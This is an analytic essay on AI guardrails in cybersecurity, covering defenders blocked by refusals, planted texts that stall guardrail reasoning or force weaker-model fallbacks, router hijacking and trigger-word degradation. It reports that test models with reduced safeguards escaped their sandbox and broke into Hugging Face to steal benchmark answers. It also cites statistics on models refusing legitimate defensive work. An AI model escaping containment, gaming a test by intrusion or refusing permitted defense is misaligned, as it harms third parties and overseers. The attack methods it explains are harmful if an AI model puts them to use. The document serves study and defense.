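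Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it, but suspected either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype.

OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse cyberattack tasks and left out the classifiers that normally block such work. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only program they could use to install software, and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them.

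So the attacker was running with reduced safeguards, while the defenders were using AI models with full safeguards. This imbalance resulted from an unusual test, but a criminal can gain much the same advantage by downloading an open model and training it not to refuse.

OpenAI describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. It doesn't suggest in its statement that the models tried to make the defenders' tools refuse, and they had no obvious reason to.

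### Why ordinary traces work like planted text

To make an AI system refuse a victim's requests, an attacker normally needs a way to insert text into them. During an investigation, the victims insert the text themselves, because they need to know what the intruder's commands did and so copy them into a request and ask how they work. Someone who wanted to reuse the commands could send almost the same request, so a guardrail that checks only the text has little basis for telling the two apart.

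Investigators can't delete the attack commands from a log the way a scanner can delete the weapons comment in the Hades malware, because the commands are the evidence.

Splitting the log into small pieces would help only partly. Suppose that 1% of the events would each set off the guardrail, and that these are scattered at random. A request containing $n$ events then gets through with probability

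$$0.99^n$$

That is about 90% for 10 events, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500. Sending every event separately would leave about 176 of the 17,613 unread, probably including some of the most important. The model would also lose the context that connects one action to the next.

An attacker could trigger such refusals deliberately. Logs record text that outsiders choose, such as file names and failed login names, and an intruder could also run alarming commands that do nothing. Investigators would have trouble telling these decoys from a real attack. Writing for SANS, a security training organization, Rob T. Lee says that the Hugging Face log was full of the agent's monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, malware that hides deep inside a system. The agent wasn't trying to confuse anyone, but the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because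 it couldn't tell the benchmark code from real rootkits.

Refusals could do more damage earlier, at the detection stage. Hugging Face uses language models to sort through security alerts, and this system was the first to detect the break-in. If a model doing this work refused to read suspicious events and the system treated the unread events as safe, the company might never learn of an intrusion.

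### Refusals in a student competition

The Hugging Face case is a single incident. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges, each consisting of one request and one reply, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests served a legitimate purpose, so every refusal was a mistake.

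The replies came from three models released in 2024. A program searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help". It also searched the requests for 11 terms associated with attacks, including "exploit" and "payload", and for signs that the work was authorized, such as "blue team", the usual name for defenders.

| Requests | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2 |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5 |
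| To GPT-4o | 10.2 |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6 |
| System hardening | 43.8 |
| Malware analysis | 34.3 |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7 |
| Incident response | 18.9 |
| Log analysis | 0 |
| With an attack term | 30.5 |
| Without an attack term | 11.2 |
| With a sign of authorization | 21.8 |
| Without a sign of authorization | 11.6 |

The zero for log analysis is compatible with what happened at Hugging Face because the two tasks were different. Campbell and colleagues sorted requests by keyword and put each into the first category that matched. The log category came last, so a request that mentioned malware or an incident was placed in an earlier one. The requests left in the log category were probably mostly questions about how to search logs, without thousands of real attack commands attached.

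The models refused to help with system hardening more often than with malware analysis. Hardening means tightening a system's settings, which doesn't require any discussion of attack methods, so this result doesn't fit well with the paper's argument that defenders get refusals because their work resembles an attack.

### How far to trust the numbers

The program that counted refusals made many mistakes. It treated phrases such as "could be used for" and "potentially dangerous" as refusals, although a helpful answer may well include such a warning. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and judged 35% to be refusals. The program had labelled 50% as refusals, and its labels matched theirs on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that about 35 of the 100 replies the program flagged weren't refusals, and that it missed about five real ones.

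Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. The errors might also distort the comparisons, which matter more than the rates. A model is most likely to add a warning when the question mentions an exploit, so the program may exaggerate the gap between requests with and without attack terms.

The paper's main comparison is between different requests that students wrote, rather than two wordings of the same request. A student who used the word "payload" may also have been asking for something riskier, although the paper describes the requests without attack terms as "semantically equivalent" to the others.

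Another test in the paper suggests that single words aren't the main cause of refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms or signs of authorization scored 0.572, while one that used embeddings of the whole request scored 0.827. Defenders therefore can't expect to avoid most refusals by leaving out a few words.

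### Telling the model that the work is authorized

Surprisingly, requests with a sign of authorization were refused more often. The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests that contained both an attack term and a sign of authorization, compared with 28.7% for those with an attack term alone. However, the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both, so the 50% is roughly five refusals.

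Campbell and colleagues also had a language model rewrite requests to remove the signs of authorization, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They present this as evidence that the signs themselves cause refusals. But they describe rewriting only the requests that models had refused, in which case the rate could only go down. Models don't give the same answer every time, so some of these requests might have succeeded if the researchers had sent them again unchanged, which they don't report trying.

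The result could still be right. Guzmán Lorenzo's small experiment also found more refusals when the prompt presented the work as a security task. Campbell and colleagues suggest that claiming authorization might backfire because it alerts the model that the request is sensitive, or because the model has learned that people who attempt jailbreaks often pretend to have permission.

If the second reason is correct, the model's behaviour is fairly sensible. Judging by the percentages, only about one in 20 of the students' requests mentioned authorization. If attackers claim authorization more often than that, the claim is evidence that the user is an attacker.

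Attackers do claim to have permission. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes an intruder who repeatedly told AI agents that the work was an authorized security test, which helped overcome their suspicion. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that Claude still refused to help steal data from an individual and their family, because authorized tests don't target particular people. A model can refuse when it notices that a request contradicts the claim of permission, without distrusting everyone who makes that claim.

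### More refusals in 2026

Newer models than those in the competition study also refuse defenders. In *open models open harnesses open security*, the developers of OpenWorker, an open-source agent program, report that they asked two coding agents to look for security flaws in OpenWorker's code. Claude Code, running Fable 5, refused. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, listed possible ways to attack the program but wouldn't go beyond a certain point. The developers finished the review with two open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3.

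In October, OpenCode also reported refusals during an attack. The company makes an open-source coding agent and runs an online service, OpenCode Console, where some customers store the keys they use to pay for AI models. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) cites the company as saying that attackers broke into an older system on the night before October 17. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the break-in may have exposed customers' keys for those companies' models.

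There is less evidence for the refusals than for the break-in. The fullest account is FintecDaily's *大批API账户被刷爆，OpenCode遭黑客围攻48小时，官方甩锅* (2026), a Chinese article based on posts on X. On October 18, co-founder Dax Raad wrote that attackers had been trying to break into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours. When another developer asked whether the models' cybersecurity guardrails had got in the way, Raad confirmed that they had done so partway through the investigation. The situation improved when OpenAI gave the team access to Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

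The refusals probably happened. FintecDaily's article includes screenshots of posts, and InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the same 48 hours of attacks and says the response exposed a wider problem for companies without vetted access to less restricted models. But the reports don't name the models that refused or reproduce the requests, and FintecDaily gets at least some details wrong or out of date. For example, it calls Claude 3.5 Sonnet a top model more than two years after its release.

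### What vetted access can do

Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This is reasonable, because a guardrail that accepted any attack log from anyone would also help people who want to learn from the log or repeat the attack.

Vetted access is the main alternative to loosening the guardrails for everyone. The provider checks who a customer is and then allows that customer's account to do more security work. Because the provider relies on this check for evidence of good faith, an attacker can't gain the same access just by claiming in a prompt that the work is authorized.

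Defenders apply for access through OpenAI's *Daybreak* programme, and OpenAI is offering them $1 billion in credits. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported in August that the programme had two tiers, with a more advanced model in the higher one. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* calls the tiers Blue and Red and says that the new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, has "high compliance" with authorized vulnerability research, which still leaves room for some refusals.

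Trusted access seems to have been more useful to OpenCode than to Hugging Face. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the two companies had made contact about the attack. By then, Hugging Face was already reconstructing events with GLM 5.2. OpenCode apparently got access while the attacks were still going on, and it helped. If the team applied after the break-in, OpenAI must have approved it within about two days, but the reports don't give the date of the application. A hospital or a small business might have to wait longer than OpenCode, which is well known in the AI industry.

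Even with immediate approval, investigators who use a hosted model have to send the attack log, and any passwords in it, to another company. Hugging Face counted avoiding this as a second benefit of running GLM itself. Avoiding it matters even more when the attacker turns out to be the provider's own model.

Clearance for cybersecurity work presumably doesn't cover other dangerous subjects. An intruder might still stop a vetted defender's model by leaving text about biological weapons in the log, which would trigger a different guardrail.

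Attackers also have a reason to steal vetted accounts. The OpenCode attackers got into a system connected with customers' keys for commercial models. If a stolen key belongs to an approved defender, the thief may be able to use a model with looser safeguards, unless the provider also ties the approval to something else, such as the customer's own network.

### Keeping a model ready

Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), argues that an exception process is not a fallback and advises security teams to test an open model capable of security work before an incident. Hugging Face also recommends testing one in advance. Attackers can already download these models, so they gain nothing when defenders keep one ready.

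A local model avoids the provider's guardrails, but it may still have learned to refuse during training. GLM 5.2 did the job for Hugging Face, and its successor deciphered the fingerprinting script that Astra refused to work on, but GLM might still refuse to read something in a different log.

Cost is another obstacle. Hugging Face had suitable machines and people who knew how to run large models. Readers of its disclosure asked whether smaller organizations could do the same, and one reader replied that GLM 5.2 runs well enough for this work on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's small desktop computers. A company that can't afford those could arrange in advance for an outside security firm to run the model.

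Whichever option a team chooses, it can rehearse with the log of an old intrusion. The log should contain the original commands and exploit code, because a guardrail that would block those might let a cleaned-up sample through.

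## Web pages and files that trap an agent's guardrail in long analysis

Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models because guardrails blocked its requests. A guardrail can also delay work by taking too long to decide. Agents are the most exposed, since one task can involve dozens of actions and the guardrail may check each of them. These checks are becoming standard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the company's coding agent now sends its tool calls through a classifier by default on individual and team plans, instead of asking the user for permission.

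In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues attack guardrails that write out an analysis before each verdict. At every step, such a guardrail receives the user's task, what the agent has read and done so far, and the action the agent proposes, such as clicking a button or running a command. The agent waits while the guardrail goes through the possible risks, weighs the evidence, and allows or blocks the action. The analysis helps the guardrail catch actions that a list of forbidden words would miss because they are harmless in one context and dangerous in another. But the guardrail also reads web pages and files that strangers wrote, and one of those can contain text that makes the analysis much longer.

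The measure of success is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{length of the analysis with the planted text}}{\text{length of the analysis without it}}$$

At a ratio of 20, the guardrail writes 20 times as much text before it decides. The short strings described earlier are meant to cause an outright block, but this attack can succeed even when the guardrail's verdict is correct. The attacker can't choose when the attack happens, because the agent has to come across the planted text during its work.

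### Slow translations and planted puzzles

Attacks that waste a model's time are older than today's agents. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for short inputs that take unusually long to process. Unfamiliar spellings break into more tokens. For example, a 16-letter word takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with one wrong letter. The researchers repeatedly varied the slowest inputs and found 50-character texts that raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from one millisecond to six seconds. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters.

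In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted puzzles in content that other people's AI systems retrieve, to waste reasoning models' time. Users often cannot see these models' reasoning. The most effective puzzles had many small steps that a model could check and redo. Sudoku puzzles took about 21,000 tokens on average, more than twice as many as International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

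In one test, an attack made OpenAI's o1 use 46 times as many reasoning tokens as usual, though it still answered every question correctly. The factor is so high partly because these questions normally took only 160 tokens. On another set, which normally took 570, the attack raised the total to a similar level, but that was only 13 times the usual number.

Newer models don't seem to be more resistant. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens and Claude 3.7 used 1,710, though Fable 5 may just reason longer about everything. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the method to robots that read text in their surroundings.

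### Why a checklist works where a puzzle fails

Zhou and colleagues tried OverThink and five other existing methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku used as a guardrail. None made the analysis more than 1.2 times as long. They think this is because a guardrail's job is to judge an action, so it treats a puzzle on a web page as more material to inspect and can reach a verdict without solving it.

The planted text looks like part of the guardrail's job. Developers usually instruct a guardrail to assess categories of risk one by one and then decide. If a web page contains what looks like a longer version of that checklist, the model tends to fill it in as though its developer had asked for it. The headings it writes then prompt more text in the same pattern, and in the worst cases it continues until it reaches its output limit.

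Measurements inside the model support this account. In runs that got stuck, the model gave the headings in its own output 9.6 times as much attention as in normal runs. Its average uncertainty about the next token fell from 0.264 to 0.132 bits, so it was mostly continuing a pattern rather than finding new risks. Low uncertainty alone is weak evidence of this, though, because any repetitive text is easy to predict.

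To find effective text, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write candidates, look at how a guardrail responded, and revise the best ones. They developed the text using TS-Guard-8B, an open guardrail model, then tested it on that model and seven others, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The analyses became 13 to 63 times as long, measured in characters.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 1.2 for older methods, because the researchers tried those methods only on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new attack's ratio on that model was about 28, which is still far higher. But OverThink was designed for reasoning models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku isn't one. Puzzles might work better against a guardrail built on a reasoning model.

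The ratio also depends on how much a model normally writes. Qwen3.5-9B produced the longest analysis, more than 520,000 characters, but its ratio was only 26 because it wrote about 20,000 characters without an attack.

### Tests on four kinds of agent

Zhou and colleagues then attacked complete agent systems. The table shows how much longer the checks became, in time where the team measured it and in tokens otherwise.

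| Agent | Where the text was | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (OpenHands) | README file | 25.9× tokens | 36.3× tokens |
| Coding agent (OpenHands) | Code comment | 5.5× tokens | 13.2× tokens |
| Team of agents (LangGraph) | Output of a tool | 10.3× time | 106× time |
| Team of agents (LangGraph) | Message between agents | 8.0× time | 148× time |
| Web shopping agent (BrowserGym) | Hidden part of a page | 27.6× time | 131× time |
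| Desktop agent (OSWorld) | Material the agent reads | 14.4× time | Not given |

In OpenHands, the model that writes the code must also rate each action's security risk as low, medium or high, as there is no separate guardrail. Since this model also has a task to finish, the researchers replaced the long checklist with security considerations that conflict and are hard to settle. The text worked best in the README, the file that introduces a software project. Agents read this file early, and the text stays in the conversation for every later rating. It also stays in the project, where it can slow down other developers' agents.

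Without an attack, each action took about 9.2 seconds, so a task with 15 actions took 138 seconds. Multiplying that by 25.9 gives about 59 minutes, the figure in the paper, but 25.9 is a ratio of tokens, and nobody timed a run of that length. The model normally wrote only about 84 reasoning tokens per action, so much of the 9.2 seconds probably went to other things that the attack doesn't lengthen. If the model wrote 40 tokens a second, the extra reasoning would add about 52 seconds to each action, and the task would take roughly 15 minutes, which is still a serious delay.

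The attack also caused false alarms. The model never rated an action as high-risk without the attack, but when the README or a configuration file contained the planted text, it rated legitimate work as medium- or high-risk. A system that blocks risky actions would have refused that work. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. It describes 20 coding tasks, but its results table counts successes out of three, so the averages may rest on very few runs.

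In the LangGraph test, one guardrail checked several agents' outputs and the messages they sent each other. The slowest check took more than 12 minutes, which is where the factor of 148 comes from, but the average for the same kind of message was 8. Text in the user's instruction had little effect. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single poisoned agent made the others wait about two minutes and cut the system's total output by 23%.

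The desktop result is the least convincing. The guardrail there, ShieldAgent, makes three checks per action and had learned in training to stop after a short answer, which planted text alone couldn't overcome. To get the increase in the table, the researchers forced the model to keep writing after it would have stopped. The attacker they describe couldn't do that, because he can only plant text and can't change how the guardrail runs. The test is better evidence that training a guardrail to be brief protects it than that the attack works.

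### When the check runs out of time

The obvious remedy is a time limit, but then the software needs a rule for checks that don't finish. It can either let the action go ahead (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules, using a 30-second limit, in a mock online shop where an agent tried ten tasks such as searching for a product or checking out.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Seconds per step | Timeouts |
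|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Attack, no time limit set | 4 of 10 | 35.3 | 5 |
| Attack, timeouts allow the action | 6 of 10 | 22.3 | 17 |
| Attack, timeouts block the action | 3 of 10 | 57.5 | 34 |

Blocking every action whose check timed out (failing closed) stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions, which gave the attacker a denial of service. Allowing those actions instead (failing open) kept the agent working, but it removes the guardrail's protection whenever a check times out.

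Ten tasks are too few to show how much either rule changes the success rate. The agent failed half of them even without an attack, and the apparent improvement, from five successes to six, is a single task. The drop from five to three is hardly stronger evidence, since chance alone would split those eight successes between two sets of ten tasks with a gap of two or more about 65% of the time. The slowdown is much clearer than its effect on success, although some of the timings are odd. One average is 57.5 seconds per step with a 30-second limit, perhaps because some steps involved more than one check.

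The defender has a third option, asking a person, which Zhou and colleagues leave out when they conclude that the attacker wins whichever rule the defender chooses. *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, an outside analysis of Anthropic's coding agent, describes a system that treats a timeout or an unreadable verdict as a block and then falls back on manual approval. The work can continue, but the user gets the interruptions that the automatic check was supposed to prevent. Someone who sees dozens of these requests may also start approving them without reading them.

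An agent that mistakes a timeout for a refusal might abandon a good plan, so it helps if the agent knows why an action didn't go ahead. According to OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex, the software reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove an action unsafe.

The rule can also depend on the action. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) proposes failing closed for high-risk actions and failing open for lower-risk ones, while recording each unchecked action for later review. After repeated timeouts, the system switches to a reduced mode so that a slow guardrail can't stop the rest of the system. In the shopping example, browsing could fail open while paying fails closed. An attacker could still prevent purchases by planting text on the checkout page, but the agent could keep comparing products. The proposal includes a working prototype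 but no test against this attack.

Blocking every action can be dangerous when the agent controls a machine. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, fails closed for ordinary actions but keeps a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for help, that the robot may take without a new check.

### Correct answers at ten times the cost

An attacker can also slow down the agent's own reasoning. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, try to do this without changing the result of the task, because obvious mistakes may set off a safeguard that ends the task early and stops the waste of computing power. If every answer is right, the user has less reason to investigate, and a guardrail that looks for harmful actions has nothing to find.

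The attack has two stages. A short planted text first leads the agent to open a page that the attacker controls. That page contains a long reasoning problem and guidance that makes the agent reason at length in later steps too. Since the agent rereads its history before each step, one visit can slow the rest of the task. The attack uses two stages because agents often shorten or summarize cluttered web pages and might remove parts of a long problem planted there.

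On shopping tasks with LLaMA-3.1-70B, the attack raised the average time from 30 to 325 seconds and multiplied the number of reasoning tokens by 9.7. Accuracy was 95% without the attack and 96.1% with it, a difference well within the margin of error for 50 tasks. Results for email and operating-system tasks were similar.

The attack is less reliable when the attacker knows less. When the attacker had LLaMA's parameters and tuned the text to each task, both stages succeeded about 87% of the time. On GPT-3.5, which the attacker could only send text to, the first stage worked 58% of the time and the second 82%, or about 48% combined. When Li, Mu and colleagues tuned the text on one LLaMA shopping task and reused it on 50 others, success fell from 87% to 31%. The 31% figure is probably the most realistic, because someone who plants text on a public page usually won't know the visitor's task.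 The main tests also use models far behind those of late 2026.

### Filters, monitors and stronger models

Filters for planted instructions are poor at detecting these attacks. Zhou and colleagues ran their texts through a classifier that detects prompt injections, and it gave them a probability below 0.1% of being injections, compared with close to 100% for classic injections. The planted texts are fluent and read like safety documentation, so a filter for unnatural language wouldn't catch them either. Kumar and colleagues' puzzles also passed three guardrails, including Llama Guard.

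A filter can instead remove whatever seems irrelevant to the user's task, but it may also remove useful material. Li, Mu and colleagues scored each piece of fetched content for relevance and discarded anything below a threshold. A fairly strict threshold cut their attack's success rate from 87% to 48%, but it also reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary tasks from 95% to 64%.

Rewording the fetched content looks more promising. When Kumar and colleagues had a model paraphrase it, reasoning under attack fell from about six times the normal amount to between 0.5 and 1.5 times. They still consider this defence inadequate, partly because accuracy also fell, from 60% without an attack to between 40% and 50%. Rewording might work less well against the checklists, because Zhou and colleagues designed some of them to keep working after other agents had rewritten them.

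Another option is to watch how much the agent reasons and stop it when the amount is abnormal. Li, Mu and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per turn on harmless tasks, $\mu$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma$. Their monitor ended a task as soon as any turn used more than

$$\mu + c\sigma$$

tokens. With $c=1.5$, the attack still succeeded 58% of the time, and the monitor stopped 28% of harmless tasks. The false alarms are high because every turn is another chance to exceed the limit. If token counts followed a bell curve, about 6.7% of harmless turns would be over it, and a task with five turns would have a 29% chance of at least one. The attack, meanwhile, spreads its extra reasoning over many turns, so no single turn has to stand out.

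Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger guardrail model isn't a reliable defence. They go further and argue that a stronger model makes matters worse because it follows the planted checklist more faithfully, but their results don't show this clearly. In the shopping system, the same planted text slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9. It slowed Qwen3.5-9B by a factor of 2.8, even though they had tuned the text on that model. They didn't test the leading models of late 2026, which might behave differently.

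### Limiting what a check can cost

A time limit on each check caps the delay, but the operator must still decide whether to allow or block an action when its check runs out of time. With a 30-second limit, checks on fifteen actions take at most seven and a half minutes in total, provided the software doesn't repeat them. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a similar defence, in which the operator measures how much time or energy normal inputs need, sets a cut-off, and returns an error for anything above it. They also warned that limiting the number of requests isn't enough, because a single request can use an extreme amount of time or energy.

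A developer can also limit how much the guardrail reads. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for production use that accepts at most 4,096 tokens and aims to answer within 100 milliseconds. In a load test, at least 90% of checks met that target throughout, although the slowest 1% missed it at 30 requests per second. The system also records how often it rejects an input for being too long, which is useful because an attacker could fill a page with text to push the input over the limit.

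Guardrails that reach a verdict without a long analysis give attackers less to exploit. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how long several guardrail designs for robots and similar agents normally take. Fixed rules took practically no time, and guardrails that made a single call to a specially trained model took less than a second per task. One that reasoned about every action took 22.8 seconds. But quick checks may miss dangers that depend on context, which is why developers added the reasoning. A system could use fixed rules for routine actions and reserve the long analysis for the few that need it.

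Claude Code already works partly in this way. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a description on a personal website, it approves read-only actions and edits inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. It also hides the contents of web pages and files from the classifier, so text planted there can't reach the classifier directly. Zhou and colleagues present their OpenHands test as relevant to Claude Code because they believe Claude Code's guardrail is also built into the agent's own model. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call before it runs, so the OpenHands results may not apply to Claude Code.

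Nobody seems to have published a test of the checklist attack on a guardrail that can't see outside content. Planted text might still reach the guardrail if the agent copied that text into a command. Such a guardrail also has to judge from the user's request and the proposed action alone, which makes it harder to notice that a web page has misled the agent.

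## Attacks that lower the quality of answers without a refusal

A weak answer is harder to spot than a refusal or a long delay, because it looks like the system's best effort. Users would have to know how good the answer should have been to notice that it was weak, and people often ask an AI system because they don't know. Even someone who finds a mistake can't easily tell an attack from an ordinary error, since every model makes mistakes.

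Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability. An outsider can cause it with a planted instruction or a backdoor, and a provider can build a safeguard that gives some users worse answers than the model can produce. A model might also underperform on its own, for example to hide an ability from its testers, but that raises different problems, which belong to the study of deceptive models.

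### The silent safeguard in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards made the model give less effective answers, without telling the user, to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording from the system card, a document about the model's safety and abilities. By contrast, flagged requests about cybersecurity or biology went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. Anthropic listed three possible methods for weakening the answers on AI development: changing the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters.

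Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The share could be much higher for the organizations affected. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than average, which would make the share smaller.

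*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch post described the other new safeguards but not this one. Protests began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics with differing objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

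When a safeguard quietly weakens an answer instead of refusing, people who are breaking the rules don't learn which requests to reword. But the secrecy also hides the safeguard's mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request set it off would get a poor answer, might build on it, and would have no reason to complain to Anthropic.

On June 10, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026), flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and programs that use the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11. The change addressed Lambert's complaint but not Howard's, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. The silent version lasted only a few days, and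 nobody seems to have measured how much worse its answers were.

### Planted text that moves a user to a weaker model

Showing users the fallback is more honest, but an attacker can try to trigger it. Anthropic says on its help pages that the checks cover everything Fable reads, including files and web search results, so text the user didn't type can set them off. The app then runs the request again on an Opus model. Anthropic said in an earlier version of the page that the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one planted passage could affect every later answer. The checks on newer Opus models also cover outside content and can trigger a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

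The LessWrong post *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) mentions downgrades caused by prompt injections but gives no data or source for them. *A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026) has better evidence, from July. Kaplan asked Claude Code, running Fable, to summarize a one-page handout on undergraduate biology, and Claude Code switched to Opus, which wrote the summary. A web page with the same content also caused a switch.

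Kaplan points out that an attacker could do this deliberately, so that a security agent misses subtle alerts or a coding agent writes incorrect code that passes its tests. However, Kaplan's company is building a product that detects such switches, and the post doesn't give the number of trials or compare the two models' answers.

The weaker model may also be easier to hijack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8*, veganmosfet (2026) planted text in a software project that moved Claude Code to Opus 4.8. A prompt injection then worked in all ten trials, with the agent's permission checks turned off. These trials don't show that the injection would have failed on Fable. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable but with fewer safeguards, resisted attacks on agents about as well as Opus 4.8 overall, although Mythos 5 had the best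 result so far on one outside benchmark for prompt injection.

It is therefore well established that a stranger's text can trigger the switch, but not how much harm this does. Nobody seems to have reported a real victim. An Anthropic manager told Goldman that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8, which gives a rough idea of what a user could lose on hard tasks, though they might lose nothing on an easy one, such as summarizing a handout.

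The user gets a notice, but may not see it if the agent is working unattended. Ordinary switches are also common enough in some fields that one more wouldn't look suspicious. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran benchmarks on Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, triggered a fallback.

Developers who call the model from their own programs have some protection, because by default a flagged request is refused rather than answered by another model. An attacker can still stop the work but can't lower its quality without the developer noticing. Developers who turn on automatic fallback can record which model produced each answer and redo the important steps on the intended model.

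### Fooling a router

Some services save money by using a router, a program that estimates the chance that a strong, expensive model would answer a question better than a weak, cheap one. The router uses the strong model only if that chance is above a threshold. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes "quality hijacking", in which an attacker puts a short text in front of someone else's question to make it look easy, so that the router will send it to the weak model.

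They tested four routers on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o, the strong model, scored 58 alone, and the weak model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 14. (The 58 is surprisingly low for GPT-4o on such problems, so the set-up may have cost it points.) If a router sends a share $w$ of the questions to the weak model, the expected score is roughly

$$14w + 58(1-w)$$

The routers normally sent half the questions to each model. When the attacker could see a router's estimates and tune the text against them, one router sent 97.4% of questions to the weak model, and the score fell from 38.0 to 15.1, as the formula predicts. With two other routers, the score fell from 38.0 to 21.5 and from 34.0 to 18.1. With the fourth, it didn't fall. On two other sets of questions, the tuned text made this router send more questions to the strong model, perhaps because gibberish makes a question look difficult.

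The attacker also has to intercept the user's messages, and someone who can do that could often do more harm in other ways. Zhang, Xu and colleagues built a detector that caught over 99% of the known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal questions on average.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

A few words in a prompt may lower the quality of an answer even if nobody designed them to. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model. The security company ran the model itself, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 system prompts that described the customer in ways irrelevant to the code, for example as a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, or 30,250 prompts in total, and used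 another language model to rate the security of the code. On 85 replies that a person also rated, the second model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When requests had no added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's replies contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the request named an industrial control system in Tibet as the customer, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. The rate increased by 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as a relative increase of almost 50%.

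The Tibet figure is based on 250 replies. If the baseline is too, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 other versions of the prompt, chance alone could produce one or two increases of that size. CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, but it doesn't publish the rate for each. It also tested "run by the Islamic State", and that rate would help show whether the model reacts specifically to Chinese politics or to any alarming group.

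An ordinary user would have little hope of noticing such a change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, someone needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

replies of each kind. For 19% and 27.2%, that is about 410 programs with the trigger and 410 without, and someone has to check all of them for security flaws.

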